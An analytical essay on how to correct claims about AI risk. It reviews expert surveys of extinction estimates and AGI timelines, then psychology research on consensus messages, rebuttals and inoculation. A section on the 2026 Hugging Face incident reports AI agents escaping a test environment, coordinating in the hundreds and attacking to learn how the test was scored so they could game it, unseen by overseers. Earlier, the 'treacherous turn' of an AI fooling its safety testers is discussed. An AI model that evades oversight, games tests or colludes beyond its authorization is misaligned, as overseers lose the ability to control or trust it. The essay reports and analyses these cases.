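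The rest of Pinker's sentence, which calls such a project "commercially dubious" and the concept of AGI "barely coherent", is harder to correct. Baum called these parts false too, and defended the concept's coherence by noting that AGI has its own research journal and professional society. Those show that people study AGI, but not that the concept is coherent. Some scholars still find it muddled. The security scholar Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that people use the term for anything from human-level intelligence to a new form of life. Someone correcting Pinker can tell readers that AGI projects exist, but whether their goal makes sense is a question to debate with him.

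### A label for one side of every debate

Baum also used "misinformation" for claims that nobody has yet shown to be false. He borrowed a definition that includes information first presented as true and later found to be false. He reasoned that superintelligence either will or will not be built, so one side of that debate must be misinformed, although nobody knows which.

Nick Bostrom worries about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI learns to fool its safety testers before they notice that it is dangerous. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel instead expects a "sordid stumble", in which an immature AI reveals that it is dangerous while people can still stop it. Baum wrote that only one of these views can be right about a given system, and that the other would count as misinformation.

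This definition can't help anyone correct claims while a debate is still open, because it depends on what people discover later. It also covers every honest hypothesis that turns out to be wrong. The doctors who blamed stomach acid for ulcers were mistaken, but it would be odd to use the same word for their theory and a cigarette company's advertisements. In practice, each side would apply the word to the other's claims. Bostrom and Goertzel might both be right, since Baum concedes that some systems could deceive their testers while others give themselves away.

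The definition fits forecasts of catastrophe especially badly. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction this century at 10% and another puts it at 1%. Survival would favor the second researcher by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, because the first gave it a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. People can examine the reasons behind such estimates, but they cannot look up the answer as they can for Pinker's claim about projects.

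Baum used the word broadly because he thought research on how people absorb false claims would be useful before experts agreed as well as afterwards. But his advice works better with the narrower meaning, under which a claim is false only if existing evidence shows that it is false, and is otherwise disputed.

### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

Several groups have surveyed experts about AI risk. The longest-running survey is by AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, which began it in 2016. AI Impacts published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The respondents had answered in December 2024, more than 18 months before publication.

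According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analyzed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

In each round, AI Impacts asked researchers when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date by which researchers gave this a 50% chance has changed a lot between rounds.

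| Round | Researchers | Year by which they gave it a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

These dates depend heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer in the 2024 round was 2098, 56 years later. That gap is almost three times as large as the change since 2016. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people ought to be able to do every job, and Grace and her colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. A corrector can fairly say that researchers now expect advanced AI sooner than they used to, but should be wary of quoting 2042 as the experts' date.

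*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that AI Impacts asked in 2023 how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the 2024 round, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers.

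The median doubled to 10%, but opinion changed less than that suggests. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. The mean, which is less sensitive to such small changes, rose by about two percentage points.

Few of these researchers think catastrophe is likely. In the pooled answers, only 26% put the chance at 25% or more. The question covers more than extinction, so someone who expects people to survive but permanently lose control of their future could give a high number while thinking extinction very unlikely.

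The low response rate is the main weakness. Suppose that everyone who ignored the invitation would have put the chance below 10%. Then the share of invited researchers at 10% or more would be about 5%, not 51%. If all of them would have put it at 10% or more, the share would be about 95%:

lowest: 0.1 × 51% ≈ 5%

highest: 0.1 × 51% + 90% ≈ 95%

In the 2023 survey round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance about bias, though people who worry about AI could still be more likely to reply than others in the same group. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that people underrate the survey's method because they misunderstand it. She and her colleagues warn that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used for sampling. They also warn that experts may not be accurate about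 an unprecedented risk.

Asked about scenarios over the next 30 years, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, and 77% were as concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, but only 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. Someone can think a 10% chance of disaster is realistic and still name a more immediate problem first.

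Respondents agreed more about research than about policy. In the 2024 round, 72% wanted more work on AI safety. Asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one, and 34% a slower one. Citing the 10% median as evidence that AI researchers wanted to slow down would therefore have misrepresented most of them.

### Forecasters and specialists

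The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict events more accurately, regularly questions a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Researchers can compare the panel's answers over time and check the short-term predictions against what happens.

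The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts made in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If this happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

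The experts' 2050 date for an even chance of AGI applies only if AGI arrives this century, a condition that is easy to leave out when quoting it. The overall chance by 2050 is nearer 0.8 × 50% = 40%, which is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. The wide range of dates shows how unsure the typical expert is, not how much experts disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separated individual uncertainty from disagreement and found that each accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts.

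In late spring 2026, the institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of an article by the news agency of that name, gives the median answers:

| Catastrophe by | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

The experts' 5% is half the median that AI Impacts reported, even though it refers to the death of a tenth of humanity, which should be more probable than extinction, other things being equal. Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap. AI Impacts set no deadline and included a permanent loss of human power, which need not involve mass death. The groups also differed, since the institute's experts include economists and policy researchers, while AI Impacts asked only people who publish AI research. Nobody has put both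 questions to the same people, so we don't know how much each difference contributes to the gap.

The superforecasters' lower figures deserve some weight because superforecasters have practice at assigning probabilities and learning from the results. But they have mostly practiced on events a few months or years ahead. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of AGI forecasts by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, points out that this skill may not carry over to novel events in the distant future.

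An early check suggests that the panel may also underestimate progress. The institute asked the panel to forecast results from METR, which tracks the length of software tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. At the start of the survey, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was one measurement of software work, and it does not show that the panel's estimate of catastrophe risk is also too low.

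*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* criticizes the wording of an earlier question that offered respondents three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress. Anyone who expected something outside all three had to choose the nearest. The catastrophe question does not have this problem, because respondents could give any probability.

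### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked about the beliefs behind the estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded, again about 10%. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9%, only about ten people, were AI safety researchers. Most of these safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship through which Field did the study.

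He asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements, including these:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
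| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

Campaigns are most likely to quote the 77% figure, which Field calls a consensus. But 77% and 43% add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These opinions are compatible. Many people think that airlines should worry about crashes and that nervous passengers overestimate the danger. We therefore can't infer much about how large people think a risk is from their agreement that it deserves attention.

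Field found that the answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that people can switch off a misbehaving system and that the risks are overstated, and they wanted AGI sooner. The other group saw future AI as an agent that people may be unable to control. They expected it to try to preserve itself and gave safety research a higher priority. The two groups may have different systems in mind when they answer a question about "advanced AI". A person who expects a better search engine and one who expects an independent actor could agree on all published experimental results and still give very different probabilities of disaster.

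Respondents who knew less about safety research also worried less, so Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. His figures support this only weakly. For "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like power and survival, the correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion, and most of the disagreement must have other sources. The correlation also doesn't show whether unfamiliarity causes skepticism or the reverse.

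### Changing the question, or the audience

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how much estimates of the risk depend on who is asked. People attending a Harvard event on the subject answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Beforehand, their mean estimate was 50.5% and their median was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The wording was slightly different and AI had advanced in the meantime, but people who attend an event about AI risk are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

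Interviews with insiders raise the same difficulty. After Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda said it was at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. Palisade acknowledged that the group was not representative. It had found people through its own contacts, and those who agreed to talk mostly had something to say. The interviews show that some well-informed employees are frightened, but not what share are.

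How a survey defines a disaster matters as much as whom it asks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the researchers used the Delphi method. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their ratings. This method makes it easier for participants to change their minds without embarrassment and harder for a famous participant to dominate.

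The Delphi study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which may explain why its results seem to contradict those of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose experts gave a 0.3% chance of catastrophe by 2030. A bad hurricane or a large cyberattack can do that much damage without threatening civilization. A journalist who reported that most AI risks had a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic would be quoting the study correctly, but many readers would picture something far worse than the experts had in mind.

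### Signatures and joint reports

In May 2023 many of the best-known people in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organizer, the Center for AI Safety, explains in *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it kept the statement short to overcome this obstacle. Supporters often cite the statement as proof of agreement, but the Center's aim was more modest.

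A list of signatures cannot measure consensus because it leaves out everyone who refused to sign or never saw the statement. Five hundred signatures could represent half of a field of 1,000 experts or a fortieth of a field of 20,000. A survey at least counts people who disagree. A statement that reducing AI risk "should be a priority" also gives no probability, and neither do the open letters about AI safety. It is a judgment about what to do, and someone might accept it because the stakes are enormous, even if they think the danger is unlikely.

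Prominent people who warn of an AI disaster disagree about how likely it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects their estimates, which range from about 50% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. This is consistent with his 50% figure, because the 10% covers only the death of all humans and only the next ten years. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". That same month, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible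 loss of control in the very near term, a phrase that could refer to 2% or 40%.

A joint scientific report can be more precise than a statement because it has room to describe evidence and disagreement. Yoshua Bengio, another AI pioneer, chairs the International AI Safety Report, which experts from many countries contribute to. In the first edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the experts wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about AI's capabilities, its risks and how to address them. But they agreed that general-purpose AI was already causing harm through deepfakes, scams and biased outputs, and that nobody could give a quantitative guarantee of an advanced system's safety.

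The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes itself as a synthesis of existing research, and its disclaimer says it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any particular contributor or the governments that supported it. Someone correcting a claim about AI risk can therefore cite the report for the studies it brings together, but cannot assume that every contributor accepts a given sentence. This makes it weaker evidence of agreement than the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, though it may give a more accurate picture of a young field.

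### Since the Hugging Face attack

Most of these surveys predate the events that made AI risk front-page news in the summer of 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after escaping from an isolated test environment. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could game it. The researchers running the test did not know the attack was happening.

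In October the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and only 8% thought it not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and almost 40% wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems.

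*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping AI development. This may be the Cybernews poll with two answers added together, so it should not be counted as independent confirmation. The shift from the 34% who favored a slower pace in AI Impacts' 2024 round might reflect the summer's events, or it might reflect the wording, since AI Impacts asked about the pace of AI worldwide and Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems. With 103 respondents, a figure near 40% has a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points even if the sample was random, which it probably was not.

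Some skeptical claims have not held up over the last few years. Serious companies are trying to build AGI and some insiders worry about catastrophe, so skeptics can no longer deny either. They also can't dismiss the idea that AI agents might act together against their developers' intentions, because hundreds of them did. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees thought an AI could not learn to deceive people, but models have since shown a tendency to scheme, according to Insider.gr, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to outwit their test.

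The opinion that AGI is too far away to worry about is harder to defend than when 42% of Field's respondents agreed with it, since researchers now expect AGI sooner. But it combines a forecast with a judgment about when to start worrying, and only the forecast can turn out to be wrong. In the Cybernews poll, 22% said that AGI already exists.

Other skeptical arguments have not been refuted. More than half of the researchers whom Cybernews polled thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19% thought current methods were enough. This supports Newport's doubts about language models, though not his certainty. The Hugging Face attack does not disprove the view that AI is a tool without goals of its own, because the agents were trying to do well on a test that people had given them. Believers reply that a system without its own goals can still do damage if it pursues a given goal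 by unexpected means. No one has refuted Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organizations adopt new technology slowly, either.

Some skeptics also object to the idea that superintelligence is inevitable. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders promote this idea to present themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe. AlgorithmWatch also criticizes talk of inevitability. People who want to stop or slow AI have good reason to agree, since a campaign against something inevitable would be pointless. Someone could accept this criticism and still think superintelligence would be extremely dangerous if companies built it.

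The computer scientist Yann LeCun, the most prominent skeptic, is the opposite extreme from Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives his estimate as 0%, while Field cites him as saying that it is below 1%. The difference is important. By the rule of probability for updating a belief,

P(doom | evidence) = P(evidence | doom) × P(doom) ÷ P(evidence)

No evidence can change a P(doom) of exactly 0% or 100%, so someone who really held either view could learn nothing from an exchange with the other side. LeCun's estimate is just under 1%, so it can change, and it makes sense to ask him what would change it.

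### Sorting eight claims

The table applies the narrower meaning of "false" to eight claims about AI risk. Correction is appropriate when the evidence already settles a claim, and engagement when informed people still dispute it. "Likely" means a more than 50% chance.

| Claim | Evidence | Level of agreement | Correction or engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies are trying to build AGI | The companies' own statements; the 45 projects that Baum cited in 2018 | No serious dispute about the fact, though people dispute what AGI means | Correct anyone who denies it |
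| AI agents have acted outside their authorization | The attack on Hugging Face, as SMARTmania describes it | Outside investigators confirmed it; people disagree about what it implies | Correct denials of the event; engage on its meaning |
| Many AI researchers take the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment seriously | 51% of those who answered AI Impacts put it at 10% or more | Strong evidence that many do, but uncertain what share, because only 10% replied | Correct the claim that only outsiders worry, and quote the full wording |
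| AI safety deserves more research | 72% in AI Impacts' 2024 round, according to Portfolio | A clear majority of respondents, on a question of priorities | Report the figure; engage on how much to spend |
| Current methods are enough to produce AGI | 19% said yes and 26% perhaps in the poll that Playtech reports | Divided, with a slight majority expecting to need a breakthrough | Engage |
| Advanced AI will try to preserve itself and resist control | 51% expected such drives in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*; experiments can test parts of the claim | Divided | Engage, and correct specific claims as experiments settle them |
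| AGI will arrive by 2050 | Roughly a 40% chance, from the Forecasting Research Institute's figures; AI Impacts' dates range from 2042 to 2098, depending on the question | Wide uncertainty, and dates that depend on the definition | Engage; correct anyone who claims that experts agree on a date |
| Extinction is likely this century | A median of 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity, according to Insider.gr; about three quarters of AI Impacts' respondents put extinction or disempowerment below 25% | Most surveyed experts think it unlikely, while a minority of well-known researchers disagree | Engage on the size of the risk; correct anyone, including those who give the warning, who says experts agree that it is likely |

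## Whether public corrections change minds

Some skeptical claims about AI are plainly false, such as the claim that nobody is trying to build AGI, but correcting them in public achieves little if it doesn't persuade anyone. Psychologists have tested corrections mainly on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified (GM) food. In most of these experiments, they randomly assign people to read either a correction or something else, then ask both groups the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' answers is probably due to the correction.

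Corrections have much more effect on what people think experts believe than on what people believe themselves or what they want governments to do. Campaigners usually care most about the last two.

### The gateway belief model

A consensus message tells the public how many experts agree on a claim. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) tested ten versions of the best-known one, that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change, in a sample of 1,104 Americans. Participants saw the figure in plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor, except for a control group of about 100 who read unrelated news. Everyone answered questions on scales from 0 to 100 before and after seeing this material.

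The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points compared with the control group. Van der Linden and his colleagues call this estimate a "gateway belief", because they think that changing it leads to other changes:

- For each extra point of perceived agreement, belief that the climate is changing rises by 0.12 points, the share of the change that people attribute to humans by 0.15 points, and worry by 0.07 points.
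- The two beliefs add a little more worry, 0.07 and 0.13 points for each point they rise.
- Support for public action rises by 0.08 points for each point of either belief, and by 0.19 points for each point of worry.

Multiplying along these paths gives the total effect of the message:

belief in climate change: 12.8 × 0.12 ≈ 1.5 points

human causation: 12.8 × 0.15 ≈ 1.9 points

worry: (12.8 × 0.07) + (1.5 × 0.07) + (1.9 × 0.13) ≈ 1.2 points

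support for action: (1.5 × 0.08) + (1.9 × 0.08) + (1.2 × 0.19) ≈ 0.5 points

Even if every step in the model is correct, a message that raises perceived agreement by almost 13 points raises support for action by only about half a point out of 100.

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, doubted that the experiment had shown even that. In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), he reanalyzed the same data, comparing people who saw the message with those who didn't. The groups differed by 1.3 points on belief in climate change and about 2.5 points on worry, human causation and support for action. None of these differences was statistically significant. Belief also rose in the control group, which had read only the unrelated news. Kahan also pointed out that people were told to assume climate change was happening when they answered the question about human causation, so their answers couldn't show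 whether anyone who denied climate change had changed their mind.

His main objection was to the later steps of the model. The experiment randomly assigned who saw the message, so it could show that the message changed perceived agreement. People who raised their estimates of agreement also tended to become more worried, but because those changes in perception were not randomly assigned, the link could have had another cause, such as people wanting their second set of answers to be consistent.

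Kahan showed that the data did not establish the model, but the data could not refute it either. His figures imply a margin of error of about 4.5 points on support for action, so an effect of half a point would have been too small to detect. Later studies used larger samples. *The gateway belief model*, a 2019 replication by the original group, tested 6,301 Americans and again supported the model. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pooled nine studies with 12,975 participants and reported significant increases in belief, worry and support for action. These results make it more likely that consensus messages have some effect on support for action, though the estimate still depends on the assumption that the model's later steps are causal.

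### How large the effects are

Van Stekelenburg and colleagues avoided that assumption in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022) by comparing people who saw a message with people who didn't. They pooled 43 experiments, 33 of them on climate change, eight on GM food and two on vaccines. One exposure to a consensus message changed perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.)

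It is easier to see what such numbers mean in terms of people. Suppose that the answers follow a bell curve, that 50 out of 100 people in the control group believe the claim, and that the message moves the whole curve by 0.12 standard deviations. The share of believers is then

Φ(0.12) ≈ 0.548

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The message would raise belief from 50% to about 55%, a gain of five percentage points. By the same calculation, an effect of 0.55 would be a gain of about 21 points.

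The effects also varied widely around the average. Van Stekelenburg and colleagues estimated that the effect on perceived consensus in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 1.32. The experiments also measured people's answers immediately after the message, so they show the effect before it has had time to fade.

Almost all the experiments took place in rich Western countries, but Večkalov and colleagues tested the message on 10,527 participants across six continents in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). A third of them read the usual 97% message, another third read that message and were also told that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, and the rest read a control message. The table gives the effect of the 97% message, and its last column uses the same conversion as above.

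| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Gain from a starting point of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived scientific consensus | 0.47 | 18 points |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 4 points |
| Belief that climate change is real | 0.06 | 2 points |
| Worry | 0.05 | 2 points |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | Less than 1 point |

The evidence leaned slightly against any effect on support for action. Večkalov and colleagues did not test the gateway model because they did not measure people's beliefs before the message. An indirect effect as small as half a point therefore remains possible. Their participants were mostly city dwellers with degrees who already estimated the consensus at 85% on average, which left less to correct than in the general population.

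The 88% message made people more confident about how far experts agree, but it did not increase their worry or support. People may have already had a roughly accurate idea of the agreement, since their average guess was 84%. Večkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may be too low to persuade people, because even a little visible disagreement among scientists can weaken a message.

Small effects can be worth having when a message costs almost nothing to send, but they may fade. Kahan cites an experiment by Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov in which a consensus message raised Americans' estimates of the probability that humans were causing climate change. Six months later, those estimates no longer differed significantly from where they had started. Večkalov and colleagues cite other studies in which the effect on perceived consensus lasted for days or weeks. A campaign would therefore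 need to repeat its message, and repetition has diminishing returns because the message has the least effect on people who already know it.

The results for vaccines are worse. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, researchers raised people's perception of the medical consensus by about ten percentage points but found no evidence that this increased support for vaccination. *When experts matter* describes experiments with 5,087 people in Spain, where consensus messages made people more likely to believe that GM food is safe but had no effect on their beliefs about vaccines. The Spanish public had many misconceptions about GM food, so people may have had more to learn about it than about vaccines. Either way, a consensus message that works for one scientific question may fail for another.

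### When nobody answers

Testing rebuttals of particular arguments, like those on Skeptical Science, requires a different kind of experiment. In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch published six online experiments, five about vaccination and one about climate change, with 1,773 participants in Germany and the United States. In each, participants heard or read a discussion featuring a science denier. In one version, a Mr Miller says that nobody should have to take a vaccine against a disease called dysomeria unless it is 100% safe.

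Schmid and Betsch then varied the reply to Mr Miller. Some participants got no reply. Others got a topic rebuttal, which gives the facts, here the vaccine's good safety record. A third group got a technique rebuttal, which explains what is wrong with the form of the argument. Mr Miller's technique is to set an impossible standard, since no medical product, not even aspirin, is completely safe. A fourth group got both rebuttals.

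In Schmid and Betsch's study, a science denier did the most damage when nobody replied. Correcting the facts and exposing the denier's misleading techniques each reduced the damage by a similar amount, about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations for people's attitudes and 0.3 for their intention to get vaccinated or act on climate change. Doing both was not clearly better than doing one, so a speaker with limited time can choose either. Someone who doesn't know the facts well can still help by exposing a misleading technique. Schmid and Betsch suggest that a vaccine researcher might prefer to correct the facts and a communication expert to expose the technique.

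The rebuttals helped most with the people the denier influenced most. In the two American experiments that compared political groups, a rebuttal made a difference of about 14 points on a 100-point scale among conservatives and 5 to 7 among liberals. Schmid and Betsch had not designed the experiments to test this, so they call the comparison only suggestive.

A rebuttal limited the harm, but people usually still ended up less favorable to vaccination than before the discussion. Schmid and Betsch therefore advise scientists to take part in a debate that will happen anyway, but to refuse if refusing would lead the organizers to cancel it. They measured opinions only immediately after the discussion, so they do not know how long the effect of a rebuttal lasts.

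### The backfire effect

Many communicators used to worry that correcting a false claim would make people believe it more strongly, an outcome called the backfire effect. The best-known evidence for it comes from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who later wrote the warning letters to state legislators that Baum admired.

Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave students mock news stories, one of which quoted President George W. Bush in a way that suggested Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some students also read a correction reporting that a US government investigation had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe that Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who did not. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who encounter an unwelcome fact may think of arguments against it, and that these arguments may leave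 them more convinced of their original belief.

The first of these experiments had only 130 participants, and the effect did not appear on every topic. The finding still became famous, perhaps because it matched many people's experience of political arguments, and it gave communicators a reason not to issue corrections.

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale, in five experiments with more than 10,000 participants (*The Elusive Backfire Effect*, 2019). They chose 52 political issues on which they expected people to resist correction. No correction backfired. On average, people on both the left and the right moved toward the facts, though not always by the same amount.

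Nyhan and Reifler responded by joining Wood and Porter for further experiments. During the 2016 presidential campaign, the four corrected a misleading claim Donald Trump had made about crime. His supporters' beliefs about crime became more accurate, but they liked him as much as before. As with consensus messages, people can accept a fact without changing the opinion that the corrector hoped it would change.

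Kahan lists two studies in which consensus messages backfired, among American supporters of free markets and among politically sophisticated Republicans. To see whether this was common, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) pooled 20 experiments with 19,200 participants in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*. They concluded that the messages may cause reactance in conservatives, meaning irritation at seeming to be told what to think, but they found no overall evidence that the messages backfire. Večkalov and colleagues found that people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists changed their estimates of the consensus more than others did, mainly because their estimates had been further from the truth.

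Corrections may still occasionally backfire, in a particular group or when the message is clumsy, but the risk is too small to justify leaving false claims unanswered. A correction is more likely to do nothing. Researchers who pooled 74 reports on correcting misinformation about science found that, on average, the attempts did not work. Corrections did better when they were detailed, when people already knew both sides of the issue, and when the issue was not politically polarized. This supports Baum's preference for detailed refutation and suggests that a campaign has a better chance before an issue becomes polarized.

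### Warning people in advance

Baum also recommended inoculation, which is named after vaccination because the message usually includes a weakened form of the misinformation and explains how to resist it.

Cook tested this with the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017). In the first of two experiments, they split about 700 Americans into five groups. People who read only a falsely balanced article about climate science gave lower estimates of the scientific consensus than a control group did, though the difference was barely significant. The article had no significant effect on whether they accepted human-caused warming or supported climate policies.

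Other participants first read about the 97% consensus, an explanation of how false balance misleads readers, or both. Reading about the consensus strongly affected estimates of agreement, but the explanation had no detectable effect on those estimates among participants as a whole. Cook and his colleagues still concluded that inoculation works, partly because of their second experiment, which used a petition whose thousands of signatories mostly had no expertise in climate science. The petition made supporters of free markets less likely to accept human-caused warming, but not when they had first read about the tobacco industry's similar use of unqualified experts. This warning taught people to recognize the tactic without mentioning climate change.

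*Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017) starts from the idea that people who lack the time or motivation to study an issue look to experts for guidance, so a false claim about what experts think can do a lot of harm. In its experiment with about 2,000 Americans, telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised their estimates of the consensus by about 20 percentage points. Also showing them a petition that disputed the consensus canceled almost the whole gain. A brief warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed explanation of what was wrong with the petition preserved about two thirds.

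More recent research by van der Linden and others has found that misinformation about the consensus reduces support for climate action, according to the psychology news site PsyPost, though it is harder to predict which beliefs and emotions it changes in the process. Van der Linden acknowledged that the samples were not representative.

This kind of protection wears off over time. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published five experiments, with 11,759 participants, on how long it lasts. Written warnings and videos could still work after a month, while the effect of games that teach players to spot misinformation faded faster. A reminder helped people retain what they had learned, and the researchers concluded that people lose their resistance largely because they forget.

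Inoculation might also make people suspicious of everything. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed experiments on the games and found that players had become more inclined to call any headline false, including true ones, without getting better at telling them apart. A larger analysis in 2025, led by Almog Simchon, covered 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants and found that inoculation did improve people's ability to distinguish true from false. Its co-authors included van der Linden and Lewandowsky, who had developed some of the methods it evaluated. The larger analysis is stronger evidence, but a good test must measure how a warning affects people's judgments of true claims as well as false ones, because a warning that makes people reject both more often would otherwise look like a success.

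### What carries over to AI

Messages can change people's opinions about AI risk. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people news headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. But Hoes and Gilardi tested warnings, not replies to skeptics or statements about how many experts agree.

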